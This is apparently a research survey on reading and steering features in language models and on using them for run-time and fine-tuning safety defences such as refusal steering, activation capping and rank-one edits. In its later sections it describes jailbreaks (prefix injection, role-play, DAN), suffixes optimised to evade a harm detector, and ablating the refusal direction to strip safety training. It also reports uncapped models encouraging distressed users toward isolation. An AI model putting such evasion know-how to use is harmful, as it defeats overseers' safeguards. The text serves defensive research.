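Probe accuracy is the easiest indicator of writability to compute and probably the weakest. AXBENCH, which Wu and colleagues released in January 2025, scored detection and steering separately on the same concepts. Across the eight methods that produce vectors for both tasks, the rank correlation between average AUROC and average steering score is only 0.29. Linear probes ranked second at detection but second to last at steering. This comparison covers only eight methods, and it compares methods rather than individual concepts.

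One of the eight methods did well at both detection and steering. It trains a single vector, whose dot product with the activations sets the strength of the push, to make example answers containing the concept more probable. The vector had an AUROC of 0.938 and a steering score of 0.543, more than twice the mean difference's steering score. So a good detector can also be a good steering vector, but its detection accuracy is a poor guide to how well it steers.

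Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tracked reading and writing through the training of Pythia models in six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers published intermediate versions of the models, and Xun used versions from eight points in training. For each of four kinds of task, all with a fixed answer format, Xun trained a logistic regression probe and steered along its direction. Xun measured behaviour by the answer margin, the logit of the designated answer minus the highest logit of any other word.

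From the earliest checkpoint, step 1,000, the probes had validation AUROCs of at least 0.990 in every model. The models' own answers lagged far behind. In the largest model, the answer margin had an AUROC of 0.524 at step 1,000 and reached 0.909 only at the end of training.

Steering did almost nothing. In 43 of the 48 combinations of size and checkpoint, its effect was within two standard deviations of the average effect of random directions of equal size. In four others, all in the first 2,000 steps, it lowered the answer margin. It raised the margin only in the largest model at step 8,000, and that effect was gone by step 16,000. About two of the 48 would fall outside the range by chance, so the five exceptions are weak evidence of either harm or benefit. An indicator that is nearly perfect at every size and checkpoint cannot be used to predict where steering will work.

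Xun describes the gap with two quantities. *Headroom* is the typical size (root mean square) of the activations' component along the probe direction before any edit. *Write-in* is the effect of a push of length 1 as a fraction of headroom:

write-in = (margin with the push − margin without it) / headroom

During training, headroom doubled in the smallest model and grew 57-fold in the largest, from 0.038 to 2.16. At the end of training, write-in was only 0.07 to 0.11% in the three largest models. In the largest model, a push almost half the component's natural size changed the margin by about 0.002.

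Xun concludes that the models increasingly represent the answer along this direction while their output depends on it less and less. The effect of steering is certainly tiny, but it is less clear that this dependence is declining. Headroom is the denominator of write-in, so write-in falls when headroom grows, even if each push has the same effect as before. Headroom also covers the whole component, including any part that is the same for every answer, so it can grow just because activations get larger.

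The study covers a narrow case. Pythia models are base models, and the tasks are far simpler than the behaviours a defence would target. Xun tried several strengths, but only at one layer per task and only with logistic regression directions, which often steer poorly where a mean difference works. The near-perfect probes at step 1,000, when the models had learned little, may also have relied on surface cues in the prompts. A replication on two sizes of OLMo 2 gave similar but less pronounced results, which counted as weak under rules Xun had fixed in advance. The results are a good reason not to infer writability from probe accuracy, but they don't show that features of a finished assistant are unwritable.

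### Alignment with the output

A probe can rely on any direction that separates the examples, including ones that later layers do not use. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, replaces the probe with the model's own output weights. The method applies the final normalisation and output weights to a layer's activation, a way of decoding called the *logit lens*. A concept's *linear accessibility* at that layer is the share of prompts for which this decoding ranks the correct next word first.

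The reasoning behind this indicator is that, near the end of the model, adding a vector d to the activations changes the logit of a word y by roughly d·γ(y), where γ(y) is the word's output vector. Steering towards a word should therefore work if d points towards that word's output vector.

Billa tested 24 concepts, each with two possible answer words, in five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each concept, Billa steered with the mean difference at every layer and recorded the largest rise in the target word's probability. The rank correlation between this rise and the concept's peak accessibility was 0.86 to 0.91. The table shows some results for Gemma 2 2B.

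| Answer words | Peak linear accessibility | Largest rise in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Europe / Asia | 41% | 19.8 |
| solid / liquid | 21% | 14.6 |
| plant / animal | 49% | 3.8 |
| even / odd | 27% | 0.6 |
| positive / negative | 13% | 1.9 |
| dangerous / safe | 0% | 0.1 |

Concepts like the last one, with no accessibility and no effect, account for part of the correlation. Among concepts with an accessibility above 10%, the correlation was only about 0.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 2.8B, but it stayed at 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three models. The indicator clearly failed for even and odd numbers. The mean difference hardly pointed towards the word "odd", which ranked below more than 13,000 other words when Billa decoded the vector itself. Billa gives two conflicting figures for the effect for gender, 1.2 and 15.1 points, so it is unclear whether the indicator failed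 there too.

Accessibility was more useful for choosing a layer. In Gemma, a logistic regression probe was over 93% accurate at every layer, yet steering at early layers did nothing. In four of five sets of tasks, steering at the most accessible layer worked as well as, or almost as well as, steering at the best layer found by exhaustive search. In another test, Billa tried to make Gemma write "Paris" where the answer was London. Steering at the middle layer, a common default, changed nothing, but steering at the layer chosen by accessibility made the model write that Big Ben is in the heart of Paris.

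These results may not carry over to the behaviours that matter for safety, because both the indicator and the measured effect depend on a single output word, and no single word marks an answer as deceptive. To study refusal in Llama 3.2 1B, Billa had to use a different indicator, how well the refusal direction separated harmful requests from harmless ones, which measures how readable the direction is. Across layers, this separation had a rank correlation of 0.945 with the steering effect. But both increased with depth, so the correlation does not show that better separation caused the larger effect.

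Low accessibility doesn't rule out steering either. The function vectors in *Steerable but Not Decodable* often worked in Llama even though the logit lens almost never showed the answers in its intermediate layers. The vectors probably carried an instruction that later layers used to compute the answer. Steering a trait such as sycophancy in a model's middle layers may work the same way. Billa's advice not to expect an effect when accessibility stays below 5% is therefore safest for vectors that push directly towards an answer word.

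### What an SAE latent responds to and what it promotes

Researchers usually choose SAE latents for steering by looking at the texts that activate them most. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that this is the wrong criterion and propose two scores to replace it. Both scores start from the 20 words that the logit lens ranks highest for the latent's decoder vector.

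The *input score* is the share of the latent's most activating tokens that are among those 20 words. For the *output score*, the researchers strongly amplify the latent while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look at whichever of the 20 words the model now ranks highest. If that word has rank r in a vocabulary of V words and probability p, they compute

P = (1 − r/V) × p

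The output score is P with amplification minus P without it.

Among 100 random latents scored from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, those in early layers mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, while late layers showed the reverse. Few latents scored high on both. One latent for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had been the previous word. Amplifying a latent for "hair", with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

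Steering worked much better when latents were filtered by output score. Generated texts contained an average of about 0.5 to 0.6 of the latent's 20 words across all latents, and 1.1 to 1.4 across those with output scores above 0.9. Random subsets of latents, equal in size to the filtered set, did no better than the full set.

Arad and colleagues then repeated the AXBENCH steering test on Gemma 2 9B. SAE latents had originally scored 0.191 at layer 20 and 0.140 at layer 31. After filtering, they scored 0.546 and 0.470, hence the claim of a two- to threefold gain. But the repeated test also gave higher scores without any filter, 0.293 and 0.387. Compared with these unfiltered scores, filtering added 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The filtered averages also leave out concepts whose latents failed the filter, whereas the averages for competing methods cover every concept. Arad and colleagues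 have shown that AXBENCH understated what SAE latents can do, but the gain from selection alone is smaller than the two- to threefold claim.

The output score comes from a small steering experiment with one prompt and one predicted word. It takes little compute and can rule out latents that do nothing, but it is less informative about a behaviour that takes a whole answer to recognise. The input score is an incomplete measure of readability, because a latent that activates just before a word appears could detect the concept well and still score zero. The rarity of latents that score high on both is therefore weaker evidence against read/write features than it seems.

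A latent's label can also stop being accurate when the steering strength changes. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied latents whose top texts contained disclaimers such as "as an AI, I don't have feelings". In Gemma 2 2B, subtracting one of these directions cut the share of answers with disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1%, as expected from the label. But it also raised the share of answers written as a collective "we" from 5.6% to 100%, in text that was otherwise as varied as normal. In Qwen3 1.7B, adding a disclaimer direction cut the share of answers with disclaimers from 87.5% to 34.4% at one strength and to zero at double that strength.

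Part of the effect in Qwen was damage to its text. At the lower strength, only 12 of 96 answers were free of heavy repetition, although the usual automatic check for degenerate text flagged none of the 96. A screen of Qwen's 50 top-ranked latents found no other coherent switch of this kind, but only because Qwen's text had already degenerated at the strengths that change its style, so the screen doesn't show that switches are rare. A developer who checks a label at one strength could see a different effect at another.

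### Agreement among the training examples

Some indicators need only the examples used to compute the mean difference. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested two of them in Llama 2 7B on 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about a different behaviour. Each training pair gives a difference Δᵢ between the activations for an answer that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. The steering vector s is the average of these differences. The first indicator, *directional agreement*, is the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and s. The second, d′, is the separation between the two classes of activations along s.

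Steering had larger effects on datasets with higher agreement or a higher d′. It also backfired on a smaller share of their test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

Lengths alone are enough to estimate how closely the differences agree in direction. The parts of the differences at right angles to s cancel in the average, so if all the differences have length L, the length of s is L times their average cosine similarity with s. In the most steerable datasets, the differences were about twice as long as s, which corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.5. In the least steerable ones, they were more than four times as long, so the average was below 0.25.

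The thesis also helps explain why probe accuracy is a poor predictor of steerability. In a dataset that was hard to steer, trained classifiers separated the two classes almost completely, but the classes' scores along the steering vector s overlapped heavily. A developer should therefore check how well the steering vector itself separates the classes, rather than how well the best available probe does.

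But this check has produced both false negatives and false positives. Sadeghi and Becker's mean differences in Gemma 3 steered the model even though they separated the classes poorly. Galeone and colleagues found a mean difference that separated invented entities perfectly, but intervening with it made hallucination worse.

Researchers can also raise agreement without improving the vector. When the training prompts included an explicit instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, the differences agreed much more closely, but the resulting vectors steered no better. This is probably because the instruction adds a similar difference to every pair, whether or not that difference drives the behaviour. Agreement can help rank behaviours under one prompt format, but it is a poor guide for choosing between formats. The evidence is also correlational and comes from one layer of one model.

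### The angle between two directions

How well a direction steers a behaviour depends on its angle with g, the gradient of the behaviour. A detector's cosine similarity with a direction already known to control the behaviour is therefore an unreliable test of whether the detector will also steer it. For example, if g points along (1, 1), then (1, 0) and (0, 1) steer equally well even though they are orthogonal to each other.

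A high cosine between a detector and a direction that works can also be misleading. Suppose a direction v works even though its cosine with g is only 0.1, an angle of 84 degrees. A detector with a cosine of 0.9 with v is 26 degrees from it, so its angle with g can be anything from 58 to 110 degrees. Steering along the detector could have five times the effect of v, no effect, or the opposite effect.

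The first problem has occurred in practice. Galeone and colleagues' detection direction reduced made-up answers even though it was nearly orthogonal to their refusal direction. Two of Soligo and colleagues' vectors also both caused misalignment despite being nearly orthogonal to each other. A low cosine therefore shows that two vectors differ, but not that one of them is unwritable.

### Does removing the direction impair the behaviour?

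These indicators are mostly meant to predict the effect of adding a direction. A defence that suppresses a behaviour also depends on whether the model needs the direction to produce that behaviour. The *necessity check* tests this directly by ablating the direction and measuring whether the behaviour becomes rarer in the model's own answers. Ablating random directions and testing general ability are useful controls, because a damaged model may also show the behaviour less often.

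A direction can pass a steering test but fail this one. For example, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* describes separate refusal directions in Gemma 2 9B. Adding any one of them was enough to cause refusal, but the model could usually still refuse without it.

A mean difference can also fail because it mixes the behaviour with something else. Suppose the behaviour depends only on the first entry of h, and the second entry tracks formal wording. If the training examples with the behaviour were also more formal, the mean difference might be (1, 3). This direction separates the training examples, and adding it increases the behaviour. Ablating it gives the following results:

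| Activation | After ablation | Effect on the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 3), formal text | (0, 0) | Removed |
| (1, 0), neutral text | (0.9, −0.3) | Reduced by a tenth |
| (1, −1), informal text | (1.2, −0.4) | Increased by a fifth |

This direction would pass a necessity check that used only formal texts, so the check should use texts that differ from the training examples in style and subject.

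When ablation fails to impair the behaviour, the direction may be wrong, or the model may be restoring what the researcher removed. Suppose two entries of h carry the same information, v points along the first, and a later layer adds the second to the first. Ablating v at one layer turns (1, 1) into (0, 1), and the later layer turns it back into (1, 1). Researchers can detect this by measuring the component along v in later layers, and prevent it by ablating v at every layer. But if a later layer responds directly to the second entry, the behaviour persists even then, although a monitor that reads v would show zero throughout.

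Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen report what may be compensation of this kind within a single layer. They chose three nearly orthogonal latents in Qwen3 1.7B. Suppressing one of them left recipes and repair instructions intact. When they suppressed all three at the same strength, 7 of 72 answers had normal sentence structure but meaningless codes in place of the content. The same thing happened in 6 of 2,400 answers for random directions that distorted the activations equally, and in none of 360 for five other sets of three latents. They suggest that the model can make up for the loss of one latent by using the other two.

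The controls show that these three latents matter as a group, but the evidence for compensation is weaker. Suppressing all three at once is almost twice as large a push as suppressing one. When the researchers suppressed a single latent strongly enough to cause a similar distortion, 1 of 90 answers contained the codes, and the confidence intervals for the two rates overlap. They also subtracted a fixed amount instead of ablating, which can push an activation well past zero.

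The result of a necessity check can also depend on when the directions are removed. In Nadaf's experiment on emergent misalignment, removing a small set of directions throughout harmful fine-tuning prevented the misalignment completely, while removing the same directions from the finished model reduced it by only 36%. The model needed those directions to learn the behaviour, but much of the learned behaviour did not depend on them.

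## What run-time defences need from a direction

A run-time defence has to detect whether something is wrong while the model is answering, and respond if it is. A readable feature helps with detection, and a writable one helps with the response. A developer who has only one of them can still build a more limited defence.

### The four cases

| | Writable | Not writable |
|---|---|---|
| **Readable** | Steer only when needed | Flag, block or return a fixed answer |
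| **Not readable** | Steer on every input | Nothing to act on |

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, describe a model that was readable but not writable: Codestral-Mamba, a code-writing model with little safety training. A linear probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 1.00, but adding a refusal direction never made the model refuse. Weak steering changed nothing, and strong steering ruined the text before any refusal appeared. The researchers attribute this to the model having learned too little refusal behaviour to amplify. A system built on this model could still use the probe to block harmful requests or send them to a human.

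One site in another model, Zamba2, had the opposite problem. Adding a refusal direction there reduced successful attacks, but a detector at the same site flagged every harmless request in a jailbreak template, even after training on such examples. Without a usable detector, the system has to steer on every input, which raised refusals of harmless prompts from 11% to 63%.

These limits apply only to what a developer can read from activations. A developer can also use a text classifier to decide when to steer. Sadeghi and Becker's gate based on the model's uncertainty about its first word did at least as well as their probe in two of three models.

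A little arithmetic shows what selectivity is worth. Suppose a detector flags a share d of attacks and a share f of harmless requests. Without a defence, attacks succeed at rate b and the model refuses harmless requests at rate o. On flagged inputs, the defence changes these rates to s and r. If flagged inputs are otherwise typical, then

attacks that succeed = (1 − d)b + d·s

harmless requests refused = (1 − f)o + f·r

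In a hypothetical case, d = 95%, f = 2%, b = 90% and o = 5%, and steering leaves s = 10% and r = 80%. A fixed refusal has s = 0 and r = 100%, while steering on every input means d and f are both 100%.

| Defence (made-up numbers) | Attacks that succeed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 5% |
| Fixed refusal when flagged | 4.5% | 6.9% |
| Steering on every input | 10% | 80% |
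| Steering when flagged | 14% | 6.5% |

Steering only the flagged inputs avoids nearly all the drawbacks of steering every input. But answering flagged inputs with a fixed refusal stops more attacks, because steering lets through a tenth of the attacks that are flagged.

### Steering on a condition

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, use one vector to decide when to act and another to act with. If c is the condition vector and v the behaviour vector, the edit is

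h′ = h + f·α·v

where α is the strength and f is a switch that is either 1 or 0. The switch depends on the cosine similarity between h and its own projection onto c. Apart from a nonlinear adjustment that the researchers make in practice, this equals |c·h| / (|c||h|), the absolute value of the cosine between h and c.

Because of the absolute value, the score is the same whether h points along c or against it, so a high score need not mean that the condition holds. The researchers therefore search for the layer, threshold and comparison (above or below) that best separate their training examples. In Hermes 2 Pro, the method steers when the score at layer 7 is below 0.048, when the activation is almost at right angles to c.

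Both vectors are first principal components, but they come from different data. The condition vector contrasts 4,050 harmful prompts with ordinary instructions, with no answers attached. The behaviour vector contrasts typical openings of refusals and helpful answers, all attached to ordinary instructions. This split resembles Zhao and colleagues' separation of harmfulness from refusal and makes the pair a read/write feature in the loose sense.

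The researchers tested the method on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused, before → after | Harmless prompts refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

Adding the behaviour vector without the condition made the models refuse harmless prompts as well. However, the harmless prompts were easy to tell apart from the harmful ones. One asked which countries use the euro, for example, while a harmful prompt requested a story that glorifies suicide. A classifier that used only the text might have worked as well as the condition did.

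A developer can also combine conditions, for example to refuse both hate speech and requests for legal opinions, or reverse one so that the model refuses everything outside a chosen subject. Reversal worked better when the chosen subject was far in meaning from the others, and it was more effective with hate speech than with legal opinions.

*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) does the same job with a single vector. It subtracts a reference average μ from the activation, and computes a push from the refusal direction d:

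push = max(0, (h − μ)·d) d

If (h − μ)·d is 2, the push is 2d, and if it is −1, there is no push. This defence needs no separate classifier, but d has to be a read/write feature in the strict sense, even under attack. Arditi and colleagues tested an adversarial suffix that lowers the score of harmful requests along the refusal direction. A suffix like that could prevent the push on the requests that need it.

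### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues also use one vector for both jobs, but they set a minimum score instead of adding a fixed push. Let v be the Assistant Axis, which measures how close the model is to its default persona, scaled to length one. Activation capping replaces h with

h − v·min(v·h − τ, 0)

where τ is the minimum. With τ = 3, an activation that scores 5 stays as it is, while one that scores 1 gets a push of 2v, which brings its score to exactly 3. The push grows with the shortfall, so an activation just below the minimum hardly changes.

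The researchers chose the minimum, τ, from the scores of 912,000 answers per model, some in the default persona and some in character. The 25th percentile gave the best trade-off between safety and capabilities, and it was close to the average score of default answers. Many ordinary answers therefore probably fall below τ, so capping also corrects answers to harmless inputs, usually by a small amount.

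Capping a single layer had little useful effect. The best settings capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, all in the later half of the model. They reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. These jailbreaks worked 65 to 89% of the time without steering, so a 60% cut leaves a success rate of roughly 26 to 36%.

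The researchers picked these settings from a large search because they did well on the same kinds of test, so the results may be somewhat inflated. The four capability tests also leave out fiction and role-play. These uses are the most likely to suffer, because requests for a particular authorial voice were among those that moved the models away from the Assistant end of the axis.

### A permanent edit to the weights

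A developer can also build the push into the model, so that nothing extra has to run alongside it. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, call their version rank-one safety injection (ROSI). They compute the mean difference s between 50 harmful and 50 harmless instructions, scale it to length one, and change every weight matrix W that adds to the residual stream:

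W′ = W + α s w̄ᵀ

Here w̄ is the average of the rows of W, so for an input x, w̄·x is the average entry of the original output Wx. The edited matrix gives W′x = Wx + α(w̄·x)s. If Wx is (0.4, 0.1, 0.1), the average is 0.2, and the edit adds 0.2αs.

The researchers describe this as a small, consistent push towards refusal. But if the output were (−0.4, −0.1, −0.1), the edit would push the same distance away from refusal. Nothing in the formula prevents this, and the size of the push has no obvious connection with how harmful the request is, so the case for ROSI rests on its results.

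Those results are good for models that already have safety training. The share of safe answers to harmful requests rose in all nine such models, with the largest rise in Yi 6B, from 81.3% to 99.5%. The success rate of attacks from the WildJailbreak collection also fell, from 90.7% to 36.7% in Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 93.7% to 61.5% in Qwen2.5 3B.

ROSI only slightly affected compliance with harmless requests in most models, although an edit that acts on every input would be expected to reduce it. Compliance with ordinary instructions rose in one model, stayed the same in another and fell by less than 2 points in five. It fell further in the two smallest, from 99.2% to 95.9% in Llama 3.2 1B and from 98.6% to 91.4% in Qwen2.5 0.5B. However, ordinary instructions are the easiest test of over-refusal, and compliance would probably fall further on requests that merely sound harmful.

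ROSI needs a model in which the direction exists. The researchers also tried it on four Dolphin models, which their developers had trained to ignore safety. In three of them, the edit made answers to harmful requests less safe. In the Mistral-based model, for example, the share of safe answers fell from 64.4% to 47.8%. The mean difference between harmful and harmless prompts carries little information about refusal in a model that rarely refuses.

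To remedy this, the researchers extracted the direction while a system prompt told the model to reject harmful requests, made the edit, and then removed the prompt. This time safe answers rose in all four models, and reached 100% in the one based on Llama 3.1 8B. Yet "Do Anything Now" (DAN) jailbreaks, which tell the model to play a character without rules, still worked on that model 82.3% of the time, down from 90.3%. Abu Shairah and colleagues say that ROSI should not be a model's only defence against jailbreaks.

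### Where to estimate the direction

All these methods assume that the developer has a direction that works. Bosco and Srinivasan argue that whether a direction works depends on where in a layer the developer estimates it. They compared refusal directions estimated from a layer's output before the layer adds it to the residual stream with directions estimated from the residual stream afterwards.

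Their main model was Falcon-Mamba 7B, a state-space model, which carries information from one token to the next in a running state instead of using attention. The attack was prefix injection, which gets the model to begin its answer by agreeing. The table gives the attack's success rate under pushes of equal size within each model. Without a defence, the attack succeeded about 98% of the time in both models.

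| Direction estimated from | Push applied to | Falcon-Mamba | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh output | Fresh output | 6% | 15% |
| Fresh output | Residual stream | 6% | 23% |
| Residual stream | Residual stream | 100% | 48% |

Where the push was applied made little difference. In Falcon-Mamba, adding the push αv to the layer's output y or to the stream x after y has been added gives the same vector, since x + (y + αv) = (x + y) + αv. Mistral is a more informative test, because another component of the layer processes the stream between the two places. The difference in Mistral was within the margin of error, although the two places could give different results at other strengths.

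The source of the direction mattered much more, probably because the mean difference in the residual stream is the sum of the mean differences in every output so far. It therefore includes every difference between the two sets of prompts that earlier layers wrote to the stream, including differences in topic and wording unrelated to refusal.

The 100% in the table is misleadingly high because, with the residual-stream direction, Falcon-Mamba mostly produced repetitive nonsense, which the judge counted as compliance. An attacker can't use nonsense, so this is more a failure to write refusal than a successful attack.

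The result also depends on steering strength. Weak pushes along a direction from the residual stream cut attack success in Llama 3.1 8B from 27.5% to 7.5%, and every answer stayed coherent. In Falcon-Mamba, halving the strength of a conditional defence that used such a direction brought attack success down to 41%. Arditi and colleagues also took their refusal directions from the residual stream, and these worked in 13 models. So the residual stream can provide working directions too, but those from the fresh output seem to tolerate a wider range of strengths.

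### How well the gate works

Bosco and Srinivasan turned their direction into a defence by adding a detector. A linear probe scores the prompt once. If the score is above a threshold, the system adds the refusal direction throughout the answer. Otherwise, the model runs unchanged. The probe's own direction detects harm well but does not control refusal, so the system adds the mean-difference direction instead.

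The table shows attack success in Falcon-Mamba for three kinds of jailbreak, along with refusals of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

| Defence | Prefix injection | Role-play | Fictional framing | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 81.5% | 87.0% | 12.0% |
| Steering on every input | 5.0% | 30.0% | 16.5% | 86.0% |
| Steering when flagged | 5.0% | 30.0% | 16.5% | 12.0% |

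The detector accounts for all of the improvement in the last column and none in the others. The test was favourable because the harmless prompts were of the same kind as those used to train the detector. On a harder set, the detector wrongly flagged 21%.

The gate also cut the success rate of prefix injection from 98% to 14% in Mistral 7B and from 25% to 0% in Llama 3.1 8B. The evidence is weak for RWKV-6, a recurrent model, because the drop from 47.5% to 27.5% was measured on 40 prompts and the confidence intervals overlap. The success rate of role-play attacks on Mistral rose from 63.5% to 78.0% with the gate.

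Role-play is hard to defend against because the model can begin with a refusal and then return to the role. Of 200 steered answers from Falcon-Mamba, 169 opened with a disclaimer, but some of these then gave step-by-step instructions. Kazei saw the same pattern in a much smaller model.

Longer answers leave more room for this. The figures above all come from answers of at most 64 tokens, or a few sentences. At 256 tokens, prefix injection succeeded 17.5% of the time and role-play 55.0%, and most of the steered answers were no longer coherent. The researchers tried other steering strengths, but none both stopped the attacks and kept the text readable. This is a serious weakness for a model that writes long answers.

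### The case for a fixed refusal

The comparison least favourable to steering comes from the same work, in which Bosco and Srinivasan replaced steering with a rule that returns a fixed refusal whenever the detector fires. On prefix injection, both defences reduced attack success to 0%, as measured by a simple check for refusal phrases. On the harder harmless prompts, the rule refused 47.5% and gated steering refused 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the undefended model.

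The gate's small advantage comes from the 21% of harmless prompts that the detector wrongly flagged. The fixed rule refused all of these, while the steered model refused 94%. The remaining 6% amounts to about 1.3 points of all harmless prompts, which is roughly the gap between the two defences.

The fixed rule is also easier to build because it needs no writable direction and no search for the right strength. It works the same way however long the answer would have been. The researchers accept these advantages and present the gate as a test of where refusal is readable, rather than as the defence they would deploy.

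Both defences fail if an attacker gets past the detector. Bosco and Srinivasan optimised a suffix against a detector that averaged its harm scores over the prompt. The detector had caught every harmful prompt, but with the suffix it caught none, and attack success rose from 6.7% to 95.0%. A detector that gave most weight to the highest-scoring tokens still caught every prompt, because harmless padding cannot lower the score of the harmful part. On RWKV-6, an ordinary DAN template stopped the detector from firing at all. Improving the steering would not have helped in either case, so a developer who wants to stop jailbreaks should probably put more work into reading than into writing.

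If every flagged input calls for the same reply, the system can send that reply without writing to a direction. Writing to a direction, or steering, is useful when the right reply depends on what the user said, or when the detector is too noisy to justify ending the conversation each time it fires. After a false alarm, a small push may leave a good answer nearly intact, whereas a fixed refusal always replaces it.

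A more practical advantage of a permanent edit such as ROSI is that it comes with the model's weights, whereas a developer who publishes the weights cannot make other people run a detector beside the model. The edit protects only against users who don't try to remove it, since ablating the refusal direction is a well-known way to strip a model's safety training.

### A test case: gradual persona drift

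Gradual persona drift is a good test of this answer because it has no obvious point at which to intervene and no single suitable reply. Lu and colleagues replayed several conversations in which a model slowly left its default persona, with a person or another model playing the user.

In one conversation, a user told Qwen3 32B about a traumatic experience that they were afraid to share with anyone. As the user withdrew further, the uncapped model encouraged them to go off-grid and promised to be their companion forever. The capped model remained supportive but steered them towards contact with other people. In another conversation, a user came to believe they were uncovering a new kind of AI consciousness, and mentioned that their family was worried. The uncapped model told them they were a pioneer, while the capped model answered more cautiously.

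The most alarming conversation was with Llama 3.3 70B. A distressed user grew attached to the model and eventually spoke of leaving the world behind, and the uncapped model's reply endorsed the idea. The capped model's reply identified the signs of serious distress.

A fixed refusal would be a poor response to any of these users. It might cut off someone who needed help, and it would interrupt many conversations that were going well, because departures from the default persona only sometimes lead to harm and a threshold on this score would raise many false alarms. Capping can work with a noisy score because it corrects small deviations only slightly and still lets the model write its own reply.

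This is the best case for a direction that a developer can both read and write, but the evidence for it is a handful of conversations rather than a measured rate of harm. The replays also kept the user's original messages, so the simulated user kept becoming more isolated whatever the capped model said.

A reminder would be a fairer comparison for capping than a fixed refusal. A system that can only read the drift could add a reminder to the conversation, telling the model to keep to its usual role. A similar reminder worked in *ContextEcho*'s coding sessions. Lu and colleagues also saw ordinary requests for explanations bring a model back toward its usual role after a persona jailbreak. After enough of these requests, it refused the next harmful question in half of its attempts. Nobody has yet compared capping with a reminder on conversations like the ones above, so reading the drift may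 be enough here too.

### Steering against over-refusal

Developers may also want to steer away from refusal, because assistants sometimes refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. The obvious method is to subtract the refusal direction, but this can weaken refusals they want to keep.

Suppose a model adds a score for harm to a score for alarming words, and refuses if the total is above 1. A question about how to kill a computer process scores 0 for harm and 1.5 for alarming words, so the model wrongly refuses it. A politely worded request for help with fraud scores 1.2 for harm and 0 for alarming words. Subtracting 0.6 from both totals lowers the first to 0.9, so the model answers the question, but it also lowers the second to 0.6, so the model helps with the fraud. With a direction that lowered only the score for alarming words, the model could answer the question and still refuse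 to help with the fraud.

The refusal direction is not specific to over-refusal, so a developer who removed it to reduce over-refusal would also get more harmful answers. When Bosco and Srinivasan removed it from Falcon-Mamba, harmful answers to plain harmful requests rose from 10.5% to 41.5%.

Lee and colleagues limited the damage by subtracting the refusal vector only when a condition vector detected a chosen category of request. This removed refusals in some categories while keeping them in others. But when they combined this method with rules that added refusals in other categories, the added refusals generally became less reliable because the conditions could conflict.

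Detector mistakes are also more dangerous when a gate removes refusal than when it adds it. If a gate that adds refusal misses a harmful request, the model still has its ordinary safety training, but a gate that removes refusal overrides that training when it fires on a harmful request by mistake. The second kind of gate therefore needs a much lower error rate on harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction would be natural to test for this, since harmless requests that the model refused still looked harmless along it.

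Overlapping directions can cause similar problems even when the aim is to add refusal. To stop a strong persona jailbreak on Mistral, Bosco and Srinivasan added the refusal direction and removed the direction that the jailbreak's persona introduced. With directions from the attention output, the two edits together cut attack success from 97% to 5%, while adding refusal alone cut it only to 77%. With directions from the residual stream, attack success was 100% even with both edits.

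The angles between the persona and refusal directions explain much of the difference. In the residual stream, their cosine similarity was 0.76, so removing the persona component from a refusal push reduces the push along the refusal direction to 42% (1 − 0.76²) of its original size. At the attention output, their cosine similarity was −0.02, so the same removal leaves the push almost unchanged.

The same pair of edits made the attack more successful in other models. In RWKV-6, with the detector bypassed, adding refusal alone reduced the success rate of a role-play attack from 19% to 8%, but also removing the persona direction raised it to 57%. In Zamba2, the two edits together raised the attack's success rate from 0% to 8.3%.

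## What defences during fine-tuning need from a direction

A developer can also use a direction during fine-tuning, to stop the model from acquiring an unwanted trait. The best-known method adds the trait's direction to the activations throughout training and stops afterwards. This works only if the direction is writable, while readability helps mainly with choosing the training data. Other methods give similar protection without requiring the developer to identify a direction.

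### Why supplying a shift can prevent learning it

Suppose fine-tuning can only add one constant vector b to the model's activations at one layer. Let L(b) be the average training loss with b added, and suppose L is lowest at b = αv, where v is the direction of an unwanted trait. Without a defence, the model learns αv and acquires the trait.

Now suppose the developer adds a vector s to the same activations during training. The loss becomes L(s + b), which is lowest when s + b = αv, so the model learns

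b = αv − s

If s = αv, the model learns nothing, because the gradient of the loss with respect to b is zero when training starts. After training, the developer stops adding s, and only b remains. The table shows the case α = 3.

| Developer adds during training | Model learns | Trait after the developer stops |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3v | Acquired in full |
| v | 2v | Acquired in part |
| 3v | 0 | Same as before training |
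| 5v | −2v | Weaker than before training |
| −3v | 6v | Stronger than with no defence |

The argument needs v to be writable on the training data. If v has no effect on later layers, adding it doesn't change the loss, and the model learns the trait as it would have without the intervention, however well v detects the trait. Any vector with the same effect on the loss will do, even if training would have found a different one, so Venkatesh and Kurapath's point that many vectors can steer equally well is not a problem here.

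The skill the developer wants the model to learn must also not depend on v, or the model will fail to learn part of that skill too. And the same constant shift must work for every training example.

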